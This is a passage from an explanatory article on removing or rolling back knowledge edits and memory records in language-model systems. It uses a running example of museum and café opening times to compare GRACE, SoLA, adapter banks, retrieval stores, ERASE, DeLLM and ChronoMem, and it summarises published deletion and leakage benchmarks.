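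Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, address long prompts, where even removing one piece at a time takes a lot of computation. Under an assumption about how stable the model's output is, their method estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε. The number of runs it needs grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method limited to such runs can improve on this rate under the same conditions. The method reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires, but accurate scores for edits 1 and 2 would still be zero.

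### What an outsider can detect

So far, the operator has been able to open the store and rerun the model. A visitor who uses the museum's service sees only the answers and may not know that a hidden prompt contains edits. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied what someone in this position can find out about in-context edits, in which a prompt placed before the question states a new fact and gives worked examples of how to apply it.

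Youssef and colleagues' detector uses only the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which some commercial services have made available. They gave three models 2,000 questions with an edit in the prompt and the same 2,000 without one. They trained the detector, a simple classifier, on half of the data and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edits it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 86.5% for GPT2-XL, 82.8% for GPT-J and 83.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

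Half of the test questions had been edited, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. The published figures imply that, for Llama, it raised a false alarm on about 21% of unedited questions. At that rate, if only one answer in a hundred came from an edit, about 96% of its alarms would be false. The unedited questions also had no prompt before them. In the GPT2-XL analysis, the edited inputs averaged 877 tokens, against 8 for the question alone. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize long prompts with examples, and the experiment included no harmless prompts of that kind. All the edits were deliberate falsehoods from one dataset, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so the results may not carry over to true corrections.

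A visitor can learn from a correct alarm only that an edit is probably present. The alarm doesn't show the edit's text, its source, or the number of edits. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most likely after the edit, but the visitor would not know which of the ten was the original.

Youssef and colleagues then tried to recover the old answer by inserting a few extra tokens between the hidden prompt and the question. They trained these reversal tokens to make the model's probabilities with the edit in place match those for the question alone, and to have little effect when there was no edit. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token was the same as it would have been without the edit. Without reversal tokens, the two matched in at most 2.2% of cases. With them, the average over all runs was 66.7% for GPT2-XL, 80.8% for GPT-J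 and 83.7% for Llama. GPT2-XL passed 80% only in its best runs.

These tokens are vectors that don't correspond to any word, so training and using them requires access to the model's internals, which the visitor doesn't have. Youssef and colleagues also looked for ordinary tokens that anyone could type. The marker for the start of a text restored 75.7% of answers in GPT2-XL and 61.1% in GPT-J, but they found no ordinary token that worked in Llama, where the success rate stayed below 1%. The trained vectors also changed between 9% and 16% of answers to unedited questions, depending on the model.

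Reversal is also less selective than a rollback, because the tokens are meant to make the model disregard everything before them. If the museum's three edits were in the prompt and the reversal worked perfectly, the model would go back to 11:00 for both the museum and the café, even if the operator wanted to undo only edit 3. Someone who can edit the prompt could more simply delete the line that contains edit 3.

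## Removing an edit from a codebook or a bank of adapters

Deleting a line from a prompt removes one edit and leaves the rest alone. Deleting an entry from a codebook does the same only if that entry and the other edits have not affected each other. In GRACE they often have, because a new edit can change the entries already stored. Whether GRACE's edits "can easily be undone", as Hartvigsen and colleagues write, therefore depends on how GRACE updates the codebook.

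### GRACE's update rules

GRACE updates its codebook only when the model has answered a question wrongly. Let h be the hidden state of that question, y the answer wanted, and ε₀ the starting radius. GRACE finds the key nearest to h. Call its distance d and its radius ε. One of three rules then applies:

1. Add: if the codebook is empty, or d is greater than ε + ε₀, GRACE creates an entry with h as its key, ε₀ as its radius and a newly trained value.
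2. Expand: if d is at most ε + ε₀ and the nearest key already leads to y, GRACE increases that key's radius by ε₀ and creates nothing.
3. Split: if d is at most ε + ε₀ but the nearest key leads to a different answer, GRACE creates an entry with h as its key and a newly trained value, and sets the radii of both keys to d/2.

Training a value takes 100 steps of gradient descent. The result depends on the question, the desired answer, the frozen model and a random starting point, but not on the other entries.

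For each later question, the system checks only the nearest key. If the question lies outside that key's radius, the base model answers, even if the question falls within the larger radius of a more distant key.

The expand rule is the main obstacle to rollback, because an edit that expands a key has no entry of its own. In the question-answering experiment, 1,000 edits produced 137 keys, so 863 edits had no entry of their own.

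### The museum's edits on a line

Real keys have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the rules use only distances, so a line is enough to show how they work. In this example, the starting radius is 1 and the museum's three questions have new, invented positions. Edit 1 ("When does the museum open?") is at 0, edit 2 ("From what time can visitors enter the museum?") is at 1.5, and edit 3 ("When does the museum café open?") is at 2.4.

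The codebook is empty before edit 1, so GRACE adds a key at 0 with a radius of 1. Edit 2 lies outside that radius but within 1 + 1 = 2 of the key, and it has the same answer as edit 1, so GRACE expands the radius to 2. Edit 3 is 2.4 from the key, which is within 2 + 1 = 3, but it has a different answer, so GRACE splits, adding a key at 2.4 and setting both radii to 1.2.

| After | Keys and radii | Edit 1's question | Edit 2's question | Edit 3's question |
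|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | None | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Edit 1 | 0 (radius 1) | 10:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Edit 2 | 0 (radius 2) | 10:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Edit 3 | 0 (radius 1.2), 2.4 (radius 1.2) | 10:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 |

In the last row, edit 2 has stopped working, although no one has tried to undo an edit yet. Its question is closer to the second key (0.9) than to the first (1.5), so visitors who ask when they can enter the museum now get the café's opening time.

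(In describing the expand rule, Hartvigsen and colleagues also write that the radius should grow to take in the new question, which could mean an increase to about 1.5 instead of 2. Edit 3 would still cause a split, with the same radii of 1.2.)

It is hard to say how often splits cause real edits to be lost. After 381 edits to the court-document classifier, GRACE's accuracy on earlier edits was 0.82, so some had been lost, but the published results don't separate splits from other causes.

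### Deleting an entry

Suppose the café's manager made a mistake and the operator wants to remove edit 3. Deleting the key at 2.4 doesn't fully undo the edit, because the first key still has the reduced radius of 1.2. Edit 2's question is 1.5 away from the first key, so it now gets 11:00. If the operator had never made edit 3, the radius would be 2 and the answer would be 10:00. A quick check would miss this if it covered only the café question, which returns to 11:00, and edit 1's question, which still gets 10:00.

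Deleting edit 1 causes a different problem, because it also removes edit 2, which existed only as an increase in the radius of edit 1's key. If the operator deletes that key before edit 3 arrives, the codebook is empty and the answers to both museum questions return to 11:00. If edit 1 had never been made, edit 2 would have created its own key at 1.5.

If the operator waits until after edit 3, deleting the key at 0 leaves only the café's key, whose radius of 1.2 still includes edit 2's question, so visitors who ask it continue to get 09:00. If edit 1 had never been inserted, the store would have keys at 1.5 and 2.4, each with a radius of 0.45, and would return the correct answers, 10:00 for edit 2 and 09:00 for edit 3. Edit 1's question would go back to 11:00, because edit 2's key would not reach it.

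As for edit 2, the operator has no entry to delete.

Edits are easy to undo all at once, because detaching the codebook restores the original model exactly. Loading a copy saved before the latest edit also undoes that edit exactly. Removing one edit from the middle of a sequence is harder.

### Restoring radii and replaying the log

With an edit log, the operator can try to repair the damage. The log shows that edit 3 reduced the first key's radius from 2 to 1.2, so the operator deletes the café's key and sets the radius back to 2. All three questions then get the same answers as if the café edit had never been inserted.

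| How the operator removes edit 3 | Radius of the key at 0 | Edit 1's question | Edit 2's question | Edit 3's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete its entry | 1.2 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Delete its entry and restore the logged radius | 2 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Replay edits 1 and 2 | 2 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |

Restoring radii always works for the latest edit, but it can fail once others have followed. Suppose that before the operator removes edit 3, someone adds edit 4 to record that the museum's car park opens at 08:00. Its question lies on the other side of edit 1, at −1.8. This causes another split, which leaves the key at 0 with a radius of 0.9.

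If the operator removes edit 3 and restores the radius of 2 from the log, this also undoes the reduction made by edit 4. When edits 1, 2 and 4 are replayed, the radius grows to 2 after edit 2 and falls to 0.9 after edit 4. Simply deleting the café's key would also have left it at 0.9, so here deletion happens to match a store that never contained edit 3, while restoring the logged radius does not. To find out which method gives the right radius, the operator has to work through all the later edits, which amounts to a replay.

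A rollback can meet the never-inserted standard and still leave a remaining edit giving the wrong answer. In the example with a radius of 0.9, the replay is faithful, but edit 2's question wrongly gets 11:00 because edit 4 would have displaced edit 2 even if edit 3 had never existed. An operator who wants correct opening times should therefore test every remaining edit after a rollback and insert again any that have stopped working.

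Replay takes more work. Hartvigsen and colleagues report an average of 0.13 seconds per edit for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that speed, replaying 1,391 of the 1,392 biography edits would take about three minutes. The operator can shorten this by starting from a copy made just before the unwanted edit. Keeping many copies is practical because the T5 codebook with 137 keys contains 210,569 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte at four bytes each. The operator can also reuse trained values, so only edits that had no entry before and now get one need new training, as edit 2 does when edit 1 is removed.

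A replay can go wrong if it applies the edits in a different order. If edit 3 had arrived before edit 2, GRACE would have given each of the three questions its own key, and all three answers would have been correct. The log therefore needs to record the order of the edits as well as the edits themselves.

A replay should also skip any edit whose answer the system already gets right, because GRACE's rules apply only to wrong answers. Suppose a visitor complained about the 09:00 answer and the operator filed edit 2 a second time. In a replay without edit 3, the system already answers 10:00 when the replay reaches the second filing. If the replay applied the expand rule anyway, the first key's radius would grow to 3, and the system would answer the café question with 10:00.

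| Procedure | What the operator needs | Work involved | Match with the never-inserted store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | The right key | Removing one key, value and radius | Guaranteed only if no other edit affected the entry or was affected by it |
| Delete the entry and restore radii | The key and a log of earlier radii | Changing a few more numbers | Guaranteed for the latest edit, but not after later edits nearby |
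| Replay | A complete, ordered log and the same base model | Repeating the later edits, or all of them if there is no earlier copy | Exact, apart from random differences between newly trained values |

Under GRACE's published rules, trying to undo an edit by adding the old answer as a new edit disables both entries. The two questions are identical, so the distance d between them is 0, and a split sets both radii to 0. GRACE uses a value only when the distance is less than the radius, so neither entry will ever apply, and the question goes to the base model. For the café, this happens to bring back 11:00. But if the café had really changed its hours to 08:30, adding that correction would also produce 11:00. A working implementation needs a separate rule for questions that are already in the codebook.

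### The rollback command in EasyEdit

EasyEdit, an open-source Python package that implements many editing methods, added rollback in March 2024, which lets users undo GRACE edits. Its developers planned to extend rollback to other methods, but two years later the instructions still listed GRACE as the only one supported.

To remove an edit in EasyEdit, the operator calls a function, spelled "rolllback" in the documentation, and gives it an "edit key". The function is meant for undoing one unwanted edit in a sequence while keeping the earlier ones. The edit key is a label for finding the edit and is unrelated to the hidden-state key in the codebook. By default, the label is the edit's new answer.

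That default is a poor choice for the museum because edits 1 and 2 share the label "10:00". The label "09:00" does identify edit 3, but in a codebook where most edits share their answers with others, the operator needs unique identifiers like those in the edit log.

The instructions don't explain what happens when several entries have the same label, or whether the function restores a radius that the unwanted edit had reduced. They also include no test of the remaining edits. If the function only deletes the matching entry, it will leave edit 2's question at 11:00 in the example above. The command is good evidence that people could remove GRACE edits in 2024, but it doesn't show whether removal left the store as it would have been without the unwanted edit.

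### One frozen adapter per edit

SoLA avoids these problems by giving each edit its own frozen module and key. During training, it adds only the new module's output to that of the frozen layer, so the other modules can't influence what the new one learns. All keys use the same distance threshold of 0.01 instead of individual radii.

If the operator stores the three museum edits separately in SoLA, deleting the café's key does not affect the other two, because SoLA has no radii to shrink or restore. Apart from the random numbers used to start training, the remaining active keys and modules are the same as if the operator had never made edit 3. SoLA therefore meets the never-inserted standard by design, and rollback requires no replay.

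The exception is a task that contains several questions, because they share a module. If the operator had submitted all three corrections as one task, deleting the café's key would return the café question to 11:00, but the module that answers the museum questions would still be affected by training on the café's hours. To remove that influence, the operator would have to retrain the module without edit 3.

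SoLA's simplicity may make it worse at recognizing rewordings of an edited question. In GRACE, a key can grow to cover similar questions, which makes rollback difficult. SoLA's keys can't grow because its threshold is fixed. To support their claim that edits generalize, Luo and colleagues plot five questions and their rewordings, and each group forms a visible cluster. But they made the plot with t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two without preserving the original distances, so it can't show whether a rewording is within 0.01 of a key.

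### Was SoLA the first reversible editor?

Luo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had achieved controllable rollback of edits before. Their evidence is the demonstration on five zsRE questions, in which the four deleted edits revert and the fifth survives. The deleted edits concern the date of an earthquake, the constellation of a star, the date of a Grand Prix, and the position held by Charles-Joseph Coursol. The remaining edit concerns who acted in the film *Blow Dry*.

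The results are as expected from the design, but GRACE could pass the same test. In the worked example, deleting the café's key returns the café question to its old answer and leaves edit 1's question with its new one, so only edit 2's question reveals the damage. The *Blow Dry* question has no obvious connection with earthquakes, stars or motor racing, so it is unlikely to reveal interference between neighbouring edits. A more demanding test would delete one of two similar edits and check the other. Checking a single unrelated edit is clearly not enough to support a rollback claim, but how many checks on similar edits are needed is a question for the testing of a deployed system.

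The claim to be first is also too broad. Hartvigsen and colleagues had made a similar claim for GRACE, and EasyEdit had offered its rollback command for two years when the preprint appeared in March 2026. *Initializing and Retrofitting Key-Value Adaptors for Traceable Model Editing* (2025) also predates the preprint. It introduces iReVa, which stores edits as key-value pairs inside the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that seem to hold much of its factual knowledge, and includes a "knowledge withdrawal test" on iReVa, described as a first attempt.

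It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that SoLA makes selective removal more reliable than GRACE does, because later edits can't alter the module and key SoLA gives each edit. This is an advance in design, but the published demonstration does little to measure the improvement in reliability.

### Why shared adapters are harder to undo

In MELO, all the edits in a batch share a block. Deleting the café's key from the index would stop that key from activating the block, but the block would still contain the effects of training on edit 3. Deleting the block would remove every edit in the batch.

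The index is also a problem, because the deleted key helped set its cluster's centre. If three keys at 0, 1.5 and 2.4 form one cluster, its centre is at 1.3. Without edit 3, it would be at 0.75. An operator who deletes edit 3 but leaves the centre at 1.3 may send later questions to the wrong cluster. To restore the store to what it would have been without the edit, the operator has to rebuild the index and retrain the affected block without it. If later changes to the index had altered which blocks other edits used, those blocks would need correcting too.

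ELDER, another adapter system, shares modules among edits more extensively. Luo and colleagues describe a fixed set of LoRA modules and a small neural network that scores them for each question. The system activates the highest-scoring modules and combines their outputs. A later edit can train the same modules again and may overwrite part of an earlier edit.

When edits share modules, edit 3 has no module or key of its own. Its effects are spread over several modules that also serve edits 1 and 2, and later training builds on parameters that edit 3 has changed. Deleting a module would damage everything else that relies on it. The operator could instead restore a copy from before edit 3 and retrain on all the later edits. Edit 3 is therefore similar to an edit in the model's own weights, except that the operator can still recover the original model by removing the whole bank.

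Luo and colleagues argue that both designs make rollback difficult, but they don't try to remove an edit from either. Their results suggest that keeping edits separate doesn't have to reduce accuracy. On the court documents, ELDER scored 0.89 on edited cases and 0.86 on unedited ones, below both SoLA and MELO. MELO did better than SoLA on one measure in the biography task, with a perplexity of 2.66 against 7.35 on sentences that were already accurate. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. The main advantage of sharing modules is that their number doesn't have to grow with every edit.

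### A larger deletion test

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) report the most informative numbers in *Engram Injection*, although they studied a slightly different problem. They asked whether a language model can store dated facts in adapters and give the one that is valid at the time of the question. One of their systems, an addressable bank, keeps facts in separate memory units that an operator can remove. They tested removal on TOFU, a machine-unlearning benchmark that divides its questions into a set to forget and a set to retain.

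| | Recall on the set to forget | Recall on the set to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the facts | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After adding the facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After removing the units to forget | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Unlike SoLA's five examples, this test has a score for each set as a whole. The first row shows that the model didn't already know the answers. After the removal, recall on the facts to forget returned to its starting level, and average recall on the other facts did not change. An average can still hide small changes to individual answers, and the test didn't compare the result with a bank that had never contained the removed facts.

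A low recall score also doesn't mean that the model's old answers have come back. GRACE and SoLA send a question to the base model when no key is close enough. The addressable bank, as published, has no such cut-off. It compares the question with the key of every unit by cosine similarity and converts the similarities into weights with the formula

p(a | q) = exp(sₐ/T) / Σ exp(s_b/T)

Here sₐ is the similarity between question q and the key of unit a, and T controls how much of the weight goes to the closest match. The sum runs over all the units, so the weights add up to 1.

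Suppose the café question has similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75 to the units for edits 3, 1 and 2, and T is 0.05. Edit 3's unit gets about 94% of the weight. If the operator removes that unit, the units for edits 1 and 2 get about 73% and 27%. Both were trained to answer 10:00, so the café question might then get that answer, although the base model would have output 11:00.

This would fail the standard that the old answer should return. It could still meet the never-inserted standard if each unit was trained independently, because a bank that had never held edit 3 would then divide the weight the same way. A wrong answer borrowed from another unit would count as successful forgetting on TOFU, but it would be a new error at the museum.

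Siavoshian and colleagues also built a joint bank with a separate unit for each version of a fact, such as an old opening time and its replacement. They could remove a unit without disturbing the others, but the bank didn't reliably select both the right fact and the right version.

Their shared adapter, a different system that stores all the facts together, also had trouble with dates. They tested it on 62 pairs of questions, one from before an update and one from after, at an interval left out of training. In the main assessment, neither of its two variants answered both questions correctly in any pair. Retrieving dated text records and putting them in the prompt gave the right answers for all 62 pairs. An operator who expects opening times to change and may need to restore an earlier one would have had better results with a text store.

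## Removing an edit from a store of retrieved text

Removing an edit from a text store can be as simple as deleting one record by its identifier, because the store has no radii to shrink and no shared modules. As with SERAC's list, deleting edit 3 meets the never-inserted standard if adding it changed no other record, nobody wrote a later record because of it, and the search scores each record independently. Keyword search slightly violates the last condition because it gives more weight to words that are rare across the store. Unless the operator recomputes the word counts after a deletion, the remaining records will have slightly different scores than if the edit had never been inserted. A scope classifier retrained with edit 3 among its examples would also need retraining without it.

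### Duplicates and rewordings

If 10:00 is false, the operator has to remove edit 2 along with edit 1. The operator can find such duplicates by deleting the record the trace shows and asking the question again, repeating both steps until the base model answers, but this finds only the records that match the question's wording.

The operator can also search the store for similar text, but it can be hard to choose a similarity threshold that matches the rewordings and nothing else. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested this on simulated conversations in which a user stated ten personal facts and later asked the system to forget one. The system deleted every message whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold, including the model's own replies. At a threshold of 0.4, the model could still answer about half of the questions about the forgotten facts. At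 0.2, it answered only 9% of them, but its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. At 0.1, that accuracy fell to 25.8%. The museum's edits would be a hard case because edit 3, which the operator wants to keep, is more similar to edit 1 than edit 2 is.

### Superseded edits

Suppose the operator reads that the museum will open at 09:30 from June and files an edit that replaces edits 1 and 2. In July, it turns out that the announcement was about a different museum, so the operator removes the new edit. Under the never-inserted standard, the answer should return to 10:00, because edits 1 and 2 would still be in force. Whether it does depends on what the store did with them in June:

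| What the store did with the 10:00 records | Answer after deleting the 09:30 record |
|---|---|
| Overwrote them | 11:00 |
| Marked them inactive | 11:00, until someone reactivates them |
| Kept them and gave priority to the newest record | 10:00 |

If the store overwrote or deactivated the earlier records, the operator needs the edit log, whose field for replaced edits lists E1 and E2.

Removing an edit that another has replaced raises the opposite problem. Suppose 10:00 was false all along, and the operator deletes edit 1 while the 09:30 edit is in effect. The system answers 09:30 before and after the deletion, so the operator can't learn anything about edit 2 from a test question. If the operator later removes the 09:30 edit, the system will give the false time again.

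An operator should also distinguish an edit that was never true from one that has stopped being true. If the museum opens at 09:30 in summer and goes back to 10:00 in September, the operator should add a new edit, because rolling back the old one would remove the correct answer to questions about July.

### Edits that repair other edits

Sometimes an edit causes a mistake that someone then corrects with another edit. With edit 1 in its prompt, the model might start telling visitors that the museum shop opens at 10:00 too, so a staff member files an edit with the correct time, 11:00. If the operator later removes edits 1 and 2, the shop edit becomes unnecessary but does no harm, because the base model would answer 11:00 without it.

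Removing an edit can make other edits false. Suppose the model tells visitors that the café opens two hours before the museum, because it compares the café's 09:00 with the 11:00 it learned in training. A staff member adds an edit with the answer "one hour". The operator then discovers that the museum does open at 11:00 and removes edits 1 and 2. The "one hour" edit remains in the store and is now wrong.

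The never-inserted standard doesn't catch this error. It compares the system with one that had every other edit, including the "one hour" edit, which nobody would have filed without edits 1 and 2. The log therefore needs another field listing the edits that each new edit relies on or repairs. The operator can then find the dependent edits and decide which are still true.

### When a new document changes old entries

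In these examples, a new edit could replace an old one but didn't change the text of unrelated records. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ERASE, a system that rewrites stored facts whenever a document arrives. It retrieves the facts most similar to the document and asks a language model whether the document supports each one, makes it false or has no bearing on it. In a second pass, the model tries to rewrite each false fact as a true one. ERASE also extracts new facts from the document and adds them to the store.

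In one example from the ERASE paper, the store contains the fact that Mary and Bob work at UPS, and a new document reports that Mary has been fired. ERASE may rewrite the fact as "Bob works at UPS". If the report turns out to be mistaken, the operator can delete it along with every new fact that ERASE extracted from it. But the store will still lack the fact that Mary works at UPS, which it would have kept if the document had never arrived.

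Each fact in ERASE has a history of the times at which the system judged it true or false. This makes some changes easy to reverse, but not rewrites:

| Effect of the document | What remains in the store | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported a fact | A "true" mark with the document's time | Remove the mark |
| Made a fact false | A "false" mark with the document's time | Remove the mark |
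| Added a fact | An entry whose history starts at that time | Delete the entry |
| Rewrote a fact | An entry whose history starts at that time | Recover the old text from a log or backup |

An added fact and a rewritten one look the same afterwards, so an operator who deletes every entry from that time will lose Bob's job as well as Mary's. The history also doesn't record the source document, so if two documents have the same time, the operator can't tell which one an entry came from. If the model used the mistaken fact when it processed later documents, the operator would have to rerun the model on those documents.

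ERASE's accuracy is a good reason to accept these complications. On questions about a stream of news articles, it was about 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral-8x7B and about 6 points more accurate with Llama-3-8B. The experiments tested adding documents, not removing them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ERASE would also spread a false fact through the store, and they point out that people can examine each operation as it happens. Saving those operations, with the text before and after, would give the operator the log needed for a rollback.

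### Records that a model writes from other records

Some systems leave the old records unchanged and write new ones from them. The evidence on these derived records comes from agent memory, where a model or program turns past conversations into summaries and other notes. It applies to an edit store only if the store also derives new records from old ones. If the museum's system kept a summary reading "museum 10:00, café 09:00", the model could still get the café's time from it after the operator deleted edit 3.

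In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a made-up secret code, let the system build its memory, and then deleted the message that contained the code. A matched agent, which never saw the code, went through the same steps with a neutral message. Any difference in how often the two agents produced the code must come from the original message. The test applies the never-inserted standard to questions about the secret, but not to all other queries.

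In the main test, the system had joined the text of all the records into a summary, which the deletion left in place. A single direct question then recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and templates. The matched agent never produced the code. When the memory held separate records and no summary, the deletion reduced recovery to zero, so the benchmark does not show that duplicates like edit 2 survive deletion.

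The 68% mostly measures how often the model repeated the code in the required format, because the summary was a word-for-word copy of the records and the model had all of it in its prompt. It does not estimate how often real systems leak deleted information. With instructions that did not match the scoring program, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium both scored zero, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

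A separate experiment tested whether a complete copy of the code had to survive. Each code had three parts, a region, a word and a number, and a public rule for joining them. The table gives the share of codes that each model recovered after the deletion, first with the whole code still in memory and then with only the three parts in separate records:

| Model | Names and templates | Whole code remained | Only separate parts remained |
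|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Familiar | 54% | 82% |
| Qwen | Unfamiliar | 59% | 62% |
| Mistral | Familiar | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral | Unfamiliar | 72% | 86% |
| Phi-3 | Familiar | 96% | 92% |
| Phi-3 | Unfamiliar | 97% | 92% |

A search for the exact code would have found nothing in the memories that held only its parts. When the number was also missing, no model recovered a whole code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in most cases.

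A recovered answer can also be saved as a new record. Saleh and colleagues took 76 cases in which Qwen had recovered the code and asked for it again in a fresh session. Qwen produced it in 64 cases when the system had not saved the earlier answer, and in all 76 when it had. Saving made little or no difference for the other two models. A filter that rejected any new record containing the exact code prevented the extra copy but left the old summary unchanged.

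### Deleting every descendant

To remove derived records, a system has to know where they came from. Saleh and colleagues recorded the sources of every summary, so they could delete each summary that drew on the secret and rebuild it from the remaining records. This reduced recovery of the secret to zero in every setting where they tried it. They describe the result as an upper bound because their benchmark had a complete record of sources.

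Ohrimenko builds the same idea into a working system, DeLLM, which manages a conversation between a user and a language model. For each reply, DeLLM records which earlier messages were in the model's prompt. These links form a provenance graph. If m is the message to delete, its dependence set is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ whose prompt contained m.

To remove a message m, DeLLM deletes m, every reply that the model wrote with m in its prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in the prompt, and so on. In one example, the user mentions living in Paris in message 1. The model had that message in its prompt when it wrote messages 2, 4 and 8, so DeLLM deletes all four. Deleting only the messages that name Paris would leave messages 4 and 8, which still reveal the location.

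This would delete nearly everything if each prompt contained the latest exchange, as is usual in chat systems, because every reply would depend on the one before. DeLLM avoids this by putting at most five earlier messages in the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the question. Even before any deletion, using this smaller prompt instead of the full history lowered accuracy on one set of human conversations, from 84% to 79% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76% to 69% with gpt-5-nano.

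The deletion itself worked well on two other sets of questions, one about fictional authors (from the TOFU benchmark) and one about personal facts:

| Questions and model | No memory | To forget: before | To forget: after | To keep: before | To keep: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 32.5% | 95% | 27.5% | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Authors, gpt-5-nano | 35% | 92.5% | 37.5% | 76.3% | 85.3% |
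| Personal facts, gpt-4.1-nano | 1% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Personal facts, gpt-5-nano | 1.7% | 100% | 2.5% | 99.7% | 100% |

The figures are accuracies, and the no-memory column shows how well each model could guess. Simply asking a model to forget was far less effective. When gpt-5-nano had the whole conversation in its prompt, its accuracy on the authors it was asked to forget rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, perhaps because each request repeated the fact.

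These results understate how much useful text deleting all descendants can remove. The questions about facts to keep concerned statements the user had made in separate messages, which DeLLM had no reason to delete. The test did not count deleted replies. If edit 3 had been in the prompt for a long answer planning a visitor's day around the museum, the café and three other attractions, DeLLM would delete the whole answer, even if the café's hours made no difference to the plan.

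Deleting all descendants can therefore remove more than the never-inserted standard requires. If edit 3 had never existed, the museum's system would still have written a summary, with 10:00 for the museum and no corrected time for the café. Rebuilding the summary from edits 1 and 2 would produce that version, whereas deleting it would leave no summary. Ohrimenko suggests regenerating summaries in this way, and mentions keeping replies that the deleted message barely influenced. But as the work on tracing answers found, it is hard to measure reliably how much a model relied on a piece of text.

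### Where the provenance record has gaps

A provenance graph covers only the links that the system could observe. DeLLM selects the model's prompts, so it can record what went into each reply, but not why a user wrote a message. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says "I live in Paris" and, separately, "I usually run next to river Seine". The graph doesn't link these messages, so deleting the first leaves the second. Conversations imported from elsewhere have no graph, so DeLLM can delete only the messages that match the request. Similarly, if a museum staff member reads the system's answer and files it as a new edit, the log will show a person as the source.

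In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how much such unlinked messages can reveal. Their benchmark has 456 invented secrets in fifteen conversations that average 2,893 messages each. A user states each secret openly and later asks the assistant to forget it. About eight other messages per secret provide indirect evidence. None reveals the secret alone, but certain combinations do. For example, a contract, a company filing and some dinner records might together show that a firm belongs to an executive's wife.

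They compared three kinds of deletion. The first removed only the messages that stated the secret and anything derived from them. The second also removed the ten messages that the system's search ranked closest to the request. The third did the same, except that a language model chose the ten from the search's top twenty. After each deletion, they asked a multiple-choice question about the secret, first through the system's normal search and then by giving the same model all the surviving evidence directly.

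The table shows the share of secrets recovered in two of the five memory designs, as a range over four models. One design stores every message word for word, and the other, MemoryBank, adds daily summaries.

| What was deleted | Stored messages: normal search | Stored messages: all surviving evidence | MemoryBank: normal search | MemoryBank: all surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statements | 57–60% | 96–99% | 40–44% | 93–99% |
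| Also ten chosen by search | 19–23% | 59–62% | 22–24% | 81–86% |
| Also ten chosen by a model | 8–11% | 41–46% | 13–17% | 72–76% |

An operator who only asked ordinary questions would think the deletion had worked much better than it had. The main obstacle was that the search missed too much of the evidence. Deleting three well-chosen messages was enough for an average secret, but in the store of word-for-word messages, the top twenty results contained only about 4.5 of the eight or so pieces of evidence. In tests on a subset of the secrets, letting the model choose from sixty results instead of twenty reduced recovery from the surviving evidence by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Deleting all twenty results instead of ten reduced it by at most 6.5 points, and in the word-for-word store, more than half of the ten extra deletions must, on average, have removed messages unrelated to the secret.

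These recoveries do not violate the never-inserted standard, because most of the evidence came before the user stated the secret and would have been in the memory anyway. Zhang and colleagues set a harder goal, that nobody should be able to work out the fact from what remains. In the museum example, a rollback of edit 1 can be faithful even if other records give the café's opening time and say that the museum opens an hour later, but it would then be false to promise that the museum's opening time is gone.

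### Restoring an earlier version of the whole store

An operator can avoid tracing an unwanted record's descendants by restoring the store to its state before the record existed. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of an agent's entire memory after every write. To roll back, it loads one of these copies and deletes all later versions. This also removes any summary or rewritten entry made after that point, whether or not anyone recorded its sources.

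Rolling ChronoMem back to an earlier version deletes all later versions. If the museum's operator returned to the version before edit 1, the system would lose edits 2 and 3 as well. To remove only edit 1, the operator would have to roll back and then replay edits 2 and 3 from a log kept outside ChronoMem.

Users can choose a version by its identifier or describe it in ordinary language, such as "before Paris trip conversation". To match a description, ChronoMem searches short notes on what each version changed, combines a keyword ranking with a ranking by meaning, and uses another model to reorder the best candidates. This search is the weakest part of the system. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, it picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the rate was 33.4% in the paper's results table but 39.4% in its text. A rollback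 also deletes later versions, so rolling back to the wrong one could destroy good edits, and an operator with an edit log is safer using the identifier.

Su and colleagues also tested whether the agent could answer questions after a rollback as though the later conversation had never happened. With Llama-3.1-8B on LoCoMo, ChronoMem, which restores the earlier memory, had an F1 score of 36.1%, against 28.9% for a system that only searched the full memory and 2.3% for one that told the model to ignore later information. A correct answer doesn't confirm that the system restored the right version, because a slightly later version will often contain the same answer.

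ChronoMem restores its own memory first and then updates any separate search index on a "best-effort" basis. If that update fails, a search could still return a record that is no longer in the restored memory. The operator should therefore check the index as well as the list of records.

### Does a deleted record still affect the search?

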